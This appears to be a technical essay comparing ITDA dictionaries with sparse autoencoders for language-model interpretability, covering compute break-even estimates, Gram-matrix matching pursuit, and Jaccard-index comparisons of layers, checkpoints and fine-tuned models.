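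Automated interpretability scores were more sensitive to a random encoder, which fixes the pattern of activity instead of the directions, and only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 in that case. Neither experiment shows how random atoms would score with matching pursuit. A better control for ITDA would use a dictionary of random vectors with the same solver, L0 and number of atoms.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained from random networks. For each latent, they used entropy to measure how evenly its activity is spread over different tokens. A latent that is active only on "How" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on four tokens has 2 bits. In random networks, latents tended to be active on one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract things.

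By this measure, atom 50 resembles the latents that SAEs find in random networks, despite its clear label. Atoms 16990 and 17002 are active on a wider range of words and look more like something the network learned. With Leask and colleagues' data, one could repeat the calculation for all 17,939 atoms and count how many are as simple as atom 50.

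## What is saved in building and what is paid in decoding

On language models, ITDA reconstructs activations less accurately than recent SAEs, so the main argument for it is that building its dictionary takes little data and computation. However, it has to run a search for every activation it decodes, whereas an SAE takes a lot of computation to train but little to use. Which method needs less computation overall depends on how many activations someone wants to decode.

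### The reported savings

Leask and colleagues say that building an ITDA dictionary takes about 1% of the time and tokens needed to train an SAE. Their timings for GPT-2 Small are a little less favourable. An ITDA dictionary took 8 minutes on average, which is 1.7% to 6.7% of the two to eight hours that each SAE took on comparable hardware, depending on its size. ITDA used 1.2 million tokens, or 0.4% of a training run with 300 million.

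Using fewer tokens also reduces storage. An activation from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so at two bytes per number, 1.2 million activations take up 5.5 gigabytes and 300 million take up 1.4 terabytes. A training run that discards activations as it goes avoids storing all 300 million.

ITDA also needs less GPU memory. The largest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model. Training one with Adam, the usual optimiser, requires storing four numbers per parameter (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), or about 77 gigabytes at four bytes each. An ITDA dictionary with the same number of atoms would need about 10 gigabytes, because it has no encoder, gradients or running averages to store.

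Training a modest SAE no longer requires special hardware, although the compute needed for SAEs is still a common complaint. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training them as compute-intensive and the supply of open ones as limited. But Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on 50 million tokens, that took about four hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, including the time to collect the activations. For models of this size, ITDA saves hours but doesn't make anything newly possible.

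### Very large models

Leask and colleagues built their dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer GPU, from 1 million activations. The GPU did not have to run the models, which take up 140 and 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more than a consumer card can hold. The researchers collected the activations with NNsight, a library that can also read them from models running on remote servers.

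*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from one layer, and they filled about 33 terabytes after compression. It modified an inference server, which is software that runs large models at high speed, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, ten such machines would take about six hours.

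Processing ITDA's million tokens would take 71 seconds on one of these machines. Even at 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example speed for a naive set-up, it would take less than three hours. So ITDA still requires a machine that can run the model, but only briefly and without much engineering.

A million tokens may be too few for such a model, though. In Goodfire's experience, tens of millions of tokens are enough for useful SAEs on smaller models, but a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. I expect ITDA to have the same problem, since it can only store activations from contexts in its sample. Without reconstruction scores for the two Llama dictionaries, it's hard to say how much they miss.

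ITDA also no longer leads in model size. Leask and colleagues reported that open SAEs were limited to models of up to 27 billion parameters. Goodfire has released an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, with an L0 of 121. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) announced two more SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and appears to be the largest model with public SAEs. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so collecting its activations takes less computation than collecting them from Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters.

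Open models have kept growing. According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. It is more than four times the size of R1. A dictionary that is quick to build could be useful for new models like this while no SAE exists.

### Counting operations

With n latents and activations of d numbers, an SAE's encoder matrix has nd entries. Each requires a multiplication and an addition, so one encoder pass takes about 2nd operations. Plain matching pursuit computes the inner products of the remainder with all n atoms at every step, so each step costs as much as a whole encoder pass:

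cost of decoding one activation ≈ 2nd × L0

Training an SAE takes more operations per token than using it. The forward pass through the encoder and decoder takes 4nd operations, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many, a rule that O'Neill and colleagues also use. Training therefore takes about 12nd operations per token. At an L0 of 40, ITDA uses 80nd per token while building its dictionary, almost seven times as many. This helps explain why ITDA reduces the time needed by a smaller factor than the number of tokens.

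The following estimate uses a dictionary of 16,384 atoms for Gemma 2 2B, so n = 16,384 and d = 2,304. It rests on these assumptions:

- The SAE trains on 300 million tokens and ITDA uses 1.2 million, each going through them once.
- ITDA uses plain matching pursuit with 40 steps, both for building and for decoding.
- The ITDA dictionary has its full size from the start. In fact it grows, so this overstates the building cost.
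- The SAE's encoder and decoder do full matrix multiplications in training, and only the encoder runs in decoding.
- Minor work, such as finding the largest inner product and updating the SAE's weights, costs nothing.
- Neither method needs repeated runs to find good settings.
- Hardware performs all operations equally fast.

| | SAE | ITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token while building | 4.5 × 10⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁹ |
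| Operations to build the dictionary | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Operations per decoded token | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁹ |

Building the SAE takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ more operations than building the ITDA dictionary. Decoding a token with matching pursuit takes about 2.9 × 10⁹ more operations than running the SAE's encoder on it. ITDA's total operation count therefore catches up with the SAE's after about 45 million decoded tokens.

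The size of the dictionary and the width of the model have no effect on this result, because nd cancels:

break-even = (6 × SAE tokens − L0 × ITDA tokens) / (L0 − 1)

The break-even point depends most on the number of SAE training tokens. It falls to about 6.5 million with the 50 million tokens of the Qwen SAE, and rises to about 1.2 billion with the 8 billion used for some public Gemma SAEs. Halving L0 to 20 roughly doubles the baseline break-even point, to 93 million.

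### Including the model's own computation

The estimate so far leaves out the operations needed to collect activations. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 5.2 × 10⁹ for Gemma 2 2B with its 2.6 billion parameters. Collecting 300 million activations therefore takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, over ten times as many as training the SAE on them. Collecting the 1.2 million activations used by ITDA takes 6.2 × 10¹⁵. With collection included, building the ITDA dictionary takes 0.6% as many operations as building the SAE, and ITDA's extra decoding operations cancel that saving after about 573 million tokens.

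This assumes that the model runs all its layers and that nobody reuses the activations. If the model runs only half its layers, the break-even falls to about 310 million. If several SAEs train on the same stored activations, the activations are collected only once for all of them, which brings the break-even closer to 45 million.

Both methods also require the same pass through the model, which doesn't affect the break-even point but makes the search a smaller share of the total compute. For Gemma, matching pursuit uses about 56% more total compute per decoded token than an SAE. For Llama 3.1 70B, with Leask and colleagues' dictionary of 17,939 atoms, the search adds only about 8% to the compute needed to run the model.

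Their study of that dictionary decoded 1.28 million tokens, so it would take about 35 studies of that size to reach even the lower break-even point in the Gemma example. If a suitable SAE is already public, the user doesn't have to train one, so ITDA uses more compute from the first token.

Trained dictionaries are also starting to need fewer tokens. BeFOND, which also searches for its codes, needed only about five times as many tokens as ITDA. But Vafaii and colleagues report that training it took 12 to 14 times as long as training a BatchTopK SAE on the same tokens. The computation its search needs depends on the number of update steps, not on L0. With the 10 steps used in testing, the search would take roughly half as many operations per token as matching pursuit at an L0 of 40.

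### The Gram-matrix shortcut

Plain matching pursuit repeats a lot of work. After each step, the remainder changes only by a multiple of one atom, so the new inner products follow from the old ones. Let G be the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between every pair of atoms, and let p be the list of inner products between the atoms and the remainder. If the search picks atom j with coefficient c, the update is

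p_new = p − c × (row j of G)

In the earlier two-atom example, with atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (1, 2), p starts as (1, 2.2). The search picks the second atom with c = 2.2. That atom's row of G is (0.6, 1), and subtracting 2.2 times this row from p gives (1 − 1.32, 2.2 − 2.2), or (−0.32, 0). These are the same inner products as before, but the search didn't compute the remainder to get them.

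Only the initial inner products now take 2·n·d operations. Each later step takes about 2n, which is 2,304 times fewer in the Gemma example. Forty steps, including the initial inner products, take 1.7% more operations than one pass of an SAE's encoder.

The same idea works for orthogonal matching pursuit. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad, in *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, call their version Batch-OMP. *Modern GPR Target Recognition Methods* (2022), a work on ground-penetrating radar, recommends it when many signals share one dictionary and gives the update as

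p_new = p₀ − G_I (G_II)⁻¹ p₀,I

Here p₀ is the initial list, I is the set of chosen atoms, G_I contains their columns of G, and G_II contains only the entries between chosen atoms. Because the refit changes all the chosen coefficients, the update combines several columns and takes more computation as the code grows. At an L0 of 40, the total is only about 1.3 times the computation of an encoder pass, excluding the work of solving the small systems of equations.

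If only operations are counted, the shortcut would raise the break-even for matching pursuit from 45 million tokens to about 100 billion. Running times improve much less, because moving data takes up most of each step on the GPU. On a GPU that performs 100 trillion operations and moves a trillion bytes per second, plain matching pursuit would need about 30 microseconds per activation in the Gemma example, the shortcut about 8, and an SAE's encoder less than 1. Measured in time and excluding collection, the break-even with the shortcut would be around 175 million tokens.

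Lubonja, Præsius and Tran (2024), in *A Practical GPU-Accelerated Implementation of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, show how much running time depends on the software. Storing G saves at most 15% of that time in their simpler version, which uses G only for the refit and still recomputes the inner products at every step. Their GPU code runs 71 to 310 times faster than the version in scikit-learn, a popular Python library that processes signals one at a time on the CPU. Someone who tries ITDA with the scikit-learn solver could easily conclude that decoding is impractical.

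The shortcut's main cost is memory, since G has n² entries. The table assumes four bytes per number and d = 2,304.

| Atoms | Dictionary | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.15 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 64,000 | 0.6 GB | 16 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 9.2 GB | 4,000 GB |

At 16,384 atoms, G fits on any recent GPU. At a million atoms, it takes up 4 terabytes, and computing its rows only as they are needed would take as much computation as plain matching pursuit. The fastest version of Lubonja and colleagues' code also stores an n-by-L0 table for every activation in a batch. For 4,096 activations in the Gemma example, these tables add about 11 gigabytes.

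This limits Leask and colleagues' suggestion to use the savings to build much larger dictionaries. A dictionary of a million atoms would also need more data. About 1.8% of the Llama 3.1 70B activations became atoms, and at that rate a million atoms would take about 56 million tokens. The rate should fall as the dictionary grows, unless the error threshold is lower.

During building, G must grow with the dictionary. Adding an atom requires computing its inner products with all the existing ones, which takes at most as much compute as one encoder pass. With 16,384 atoms, this is a tiny part of the total compute.

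### Vocabulary dictionaries

J-lens vectors have different compute requirements from ITDA. They need one backward pass per dimension for each prompt, so 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens and 2,304 dimensions require backward passes over about 295 million tokens. If computing gradients only for activations takes about as much compute as a forward pass, the total is close to the compute needed to collect activations for the SAE in the estimate. The ten prompts that were enough to beat the older lenses would take 1% of that compute.

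Decoding takes a lot of compute because the dictionary is as large as the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so each step of the search takes almost 16 times as much compute as with 16,384 atoms, and the Gram matrix would take 262 gigabytes. Restricting the dictionary to common whole words would reduce both compute and memory.

### Which method suits which use

Leask and colleagues see ITDA as most useful for very large models and for studies that need many dictionaries. A study of every layer in five copies of GPT-2 Small, for example, would need 60 dictionaries. At the reported speeds, building them would take 8 hours with ITDA and 120 to 480 hours with SAEs. Following a model through training also requires many dictionaries, one for each checkpoint, and researchers may decode only a few thousand tokens with each. If public SAEs exist for a model, Leask and colleagues don't recommend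 replacing them in established uses, such as tracing which features contribute to the model's output.

ITDA also suits someone who wants to examine a few prompts on a model that has no SAE. Decoding 1,000 tokens in the Gemma example takes about 3 × 10¹² operations, which a consumer GPU can do in a fraction of a second, so even the plain solver is fast enough.

An SAE is the better choice for decoding the same layer repeatedly. A monitor that checks every token of a deployed model could quickly pass 573 million tokens. It also needs each code without delay, and matching pursuit must run its 40 steps in sequence. Searching billions of tokens for the passages that activate each atom most strongly has the same problem. ITDA might still be practical for such work if the dictionary is small enough to use the Gram matrix, but it would still reconstruct activations less accurately.

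## Comparing models by the prompts their dictionaries keep

These dictionaries are quick to build, so it is practical to make them for many layers, copies or training checkpoints of a model. Every atom in an ITDA dictionary is the activation of a known prompt and token, which serve as its label. Leask and colleagues measure how much two dictionaries have in common by counting the labels that appear in both.

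### Why SAE latents don't line up

The activations of two copies of a network can differ by a rotation, so even if perfect SAEs for both had a latent for "French", the cosine similarity between the two atoms could be zero. Cosine similarity isn't defined between atoms from GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024. Latent 50 in one SAE also has no particular relation to latent 50 in another, because shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change its reconstructions.

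Researchers therefore have to pair the latents first. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the one in the other SAE whose coefficients correlated most strongly with its own. This takes over a billion correlations for two SAEs of 32,768 latents, the size they used for Pythia. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, and pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword. The remaining latents were arranged similarly in different models, but the filtering had already removed many of the poor matches.

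SAE latents also vary with the random seed, even on a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, counting two latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared only decoder directions and found better agreement on GPT-2. Across 96 SAEs, a latent had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, and the latents that rarely reappeared contributed little to reconstruction. Much of an SAE is therefore reproducible, but some differences between two models' SAEs will still come from the seeds.

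### The Jaccard index

ITDA needs no pairing step if both dictionaries come from the same text, because a label such as "prompt 7006, token 30" means the same thing for both models. Leask and colleagues measure the overlap with the Jaccard index:

S = |D₀ ∩ D₁| / |D₀ ∪ D₁|

The numerator is the number of labels in both dictionaries, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Two dictionaries of 1,000 atoms each with 700 labels in common have 1,300 distinct labels in total, so they score 700/1,300, or 0.54. With 500 in common, they would score 0.33. Dictionaries of unequal size cannot score 1. If one has 500 atoms and the other has those 500 plus 500 more, the index is 0.5.

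Like relative representations, the set of prompts a dictionary keeps stays the same when the model's activations are rotated. A label is missing when the atoms already in the dictionary reconstructed that prompt's activation well enough, so a missing label doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

### Matching layers

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed a simple test for any similarity index. The test uses two copies of a network trained from different random weights. For each layer of the first copy, the index is used to find the most similar layer of the second. The index's score is the share of layers whose match is in the same position.

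"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" favours linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products between inputs' activations in one network with those in another. On small image networks, CKA matched 99.3% of layers to their counterparts. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which looks for correlated combinations of each layer's main directions, matched at most 15.1%.

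Leask and colleagues repeated the test on five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium:

| Index | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| ITDA (Jaccard index) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Guessing would score about 0.08 on the small model, which has 12 layers, and 0.04 on the medium one, which has 24.

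On GPT-2 small, ITDA leads relative representations by one point. Five copies of the model give 20 ordered pairs, with roughly 240 layers to match, so one point is two or three matches. That difference is no reason to prefer a sparse dictionary to a list of similarities with random anchors. On GPT-2 medium, ITDA leads by 11 points, or about 50 matches out of 480. This is much better evidence, although all of these matches come from the same five copies and the scores have no error margins.

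ITDA may also have benefited from differences in activation scale, which CKA ignores by design. Kornblith and colleagues argue that multiplying all of a network's activations by the same number should not affect a similarity index. It can affect ITDA's index because ITDA uses a fixed error threshold. In the earlier example stream of (2, 0), (1.9, 0.3), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), three of the four activations entered the dictionary. If a second model's activations were the same but three times as long, the error on the second activation would rise from 0.09 to 0.81, above the threshold of 0.5. All four would then enter, and the index would be 0.75 even though the two models differ only in scale.

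In many transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. At a fixed threshold, deeper layers would tend to have larger dictionaries, and corresponding layers in two copies would have dictionaries of similar size. Part of ITDA's accuracy could come from matching those sizes. Cropping every dictionary to the same size would remove this effect, but Leask and colleagues don't say whether they did so here.

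The ITDA paper calls its result state of the art, but the comparison includes only four other methods. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) covers many more, among them orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit another as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. One of its tests checks whether a method rates nearby layers of a model as more similar than distant ones. On the small language model SmolLM2, orthogonal Procrustes did so in 95 to 97% of comparisons, and SVCCA in 85 to 87%. These figures can't be compared with ITDA's because the tasks are different, but orthogonal Procrustes would have been a stronger baseline than SVCCA.

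### Whole models

Leask and colleagues also pooled the dictionaries from all of a model's layers and compared the pools. Two copies of the same architecture scored between 0.56 and 0.59, while a GPT-2 small and a GPT-2 medium scored 0.46 or 0.47, so the index separates the two kinds of pair perfectly. If all the pools were the same size, two copies of the same architecture would share about 73% of their labels, and a small and a medium would share about 63%.

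The pools probably differ in size, because GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers. Suppose the small model's pool has 1,000 labels and the medium model's has 1,300. If they shared 730 labels, about as many as two copies of the small model would, the index would be 730/1,570, or 0.46. A modest difference in pool size could therefore produce the whole gap. Leask and colleagues describe the comparison as a brief test, and publishing the pool sizes would do much to show whether size explains the gap.

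The score two unrelated models would get is also unclear. While the dictionary is nearly empty, ITDA adds almost every activation it processes, whatever the model. If 500 of each dictionary's 1,000 atoms were added for this reason, two models with nothing else in common would still score 0.33.

Untrained models would be a useful control. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured CKA between pairs of language models and found an average of 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for randomly initialised ones. Evidently, much of the similarity that CKA detects can come from the architecture rather than from training. The same might be true of the Jaccard index, which nobody seems to have tried on untrained models.

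### Training checkpoints

Earlier studies using other indexes found that a network's first layers settle before its later ones. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) used CKA to show this for the Pythia language models. Leask and colleagues repeated the study with ITDA on the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They built a dictionary for every layer except the last at intervals of 10,000 training steps, more than 500 in all, and compared each with the same layer's dictionary at the end of training.

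For the first two layers, the index reached 1 during the last third of training, so their dictionaries had stopped changing. No other layer's dictionary stopped changing before training ended. At the second-to-last checkpoint, the index decreased with layer depth.

This agrees with the earlier findings, and a score of 1 is demanding, since a single different atom rules it out. Early activations depend mostly on the current token, which could explain why the same prompts keep entering the dictionary. But early activations also tend to have small norms, so few of them may exceed the error threshold. The dictionary would then contain little besides its starting atoms, which could be the same at every checkpoint even while the layer is still changing. The number of atoms per layer would show which explanation is right.

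### Same text, same order, same settings

A comparison makes sense only if both models process the same text in the same order. When the example stream ran backwards, ITDA kept (1.9, 0.3) instead of (2, 0), and the other two activations stayed the same. The two dictionaries share two of four distinct labels, so a model compared with itself across the two orders scores only 0.5.

The two activations that changed places are near-duplicates, so the dictionaries cover almost the same directions. The index counts the atoms as entirely different because it compares labels, not vectors. Keeping the order fixed doesn't fully prevent this mismatch, because a small difference between two models can push an activation over the threshold in only one of them, and that atom then affects which later activations enter the dictionary.

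A looser index could also count near matches. For each prompt found only in the second dictionary, one could run the first model on it and check whether the first dictionary has an atom whose cosine similarity to the resulting activation is above, say, 0.9. This would take one extra run per prompt and still need no map between the two models' activations.

The threshold and L0 also have to match, because the score depends on both. A score of 0.54 may not mean the same thing in two studies that use different settings. A threshold near zero admits almost every activation, and a very high one admits nothing beyond the starting atoms, so at either extreme any two models would score close to 1. The index can distinguish models only between these extremes. Leask and colleagues don't report how their results change with the threshold or L0.

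The models must also split text into the same tokens. All copies of GPT-2 in the layer-matching test share a tokeniser, as do the Pythia models. If one tokeniser treats "surprising" as a single token and another splits it into two, their token numbers no longer refer to the same text. One could keep only the positions where both tokenisers end a token at the same character, but this would lose some of the data. Lan and colleagues' method for SAEs also requires the same tokens, because it correlates latents token by token.

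### Base and fine-tuned models

Leask and colleagues suggest using ITDA to find out what fine-tuning changes in a model, for example whether it makes a chat model more sycophantic. They did not test the idea, and no published study appears to have done so since.

The conditions are easy to meet with a fine-tuned model and its base model, because the fine-tuned model normally keeps the same tokeniser and can process the same text. A researcher could build a dictionary for each model and read the prompts that appear only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary. Many of these prompts would probably be uninteresting, since a tiny change in the activations can replace one prompt with a near-duplicate.

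ITDA's main advantage also matters less here, because a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Its activations often remain directly comparable with the base model's, and SAEs sometimes transfer between the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted one model's activations from the other's, which requires no dictionary. For models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, the differences on the first few tokens of random text were enough to reveal the subject.

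Most work on comparing models involves training. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that learns one set of latents for two models, with each latent having a separate decoder direction in each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some latents for each model alone and applied the method to models with different architectures and tokenisers. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a latent specific to Qwen for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one specific to Llama for American exceptionalism. Adding these directions to the models' activations changed their answers accordingly. Training used 100 million activation pairs, about 80 times as many tokens as ITDA used for its dictionaries. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead tests whether a model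 trained to describe single activations in words can also describe the difference between two.

ITDA would have to pass a similar test, in which the prompts found in only one dictionary point to a real difference in behaviour. One could fine-tune a model on a known subject, then build dictionaries for the base and fine-tuned models from text that includes some passages on that subject. If the method works, the subject should come up in a larger share of the prompts found only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary than of those found only in the base model's.
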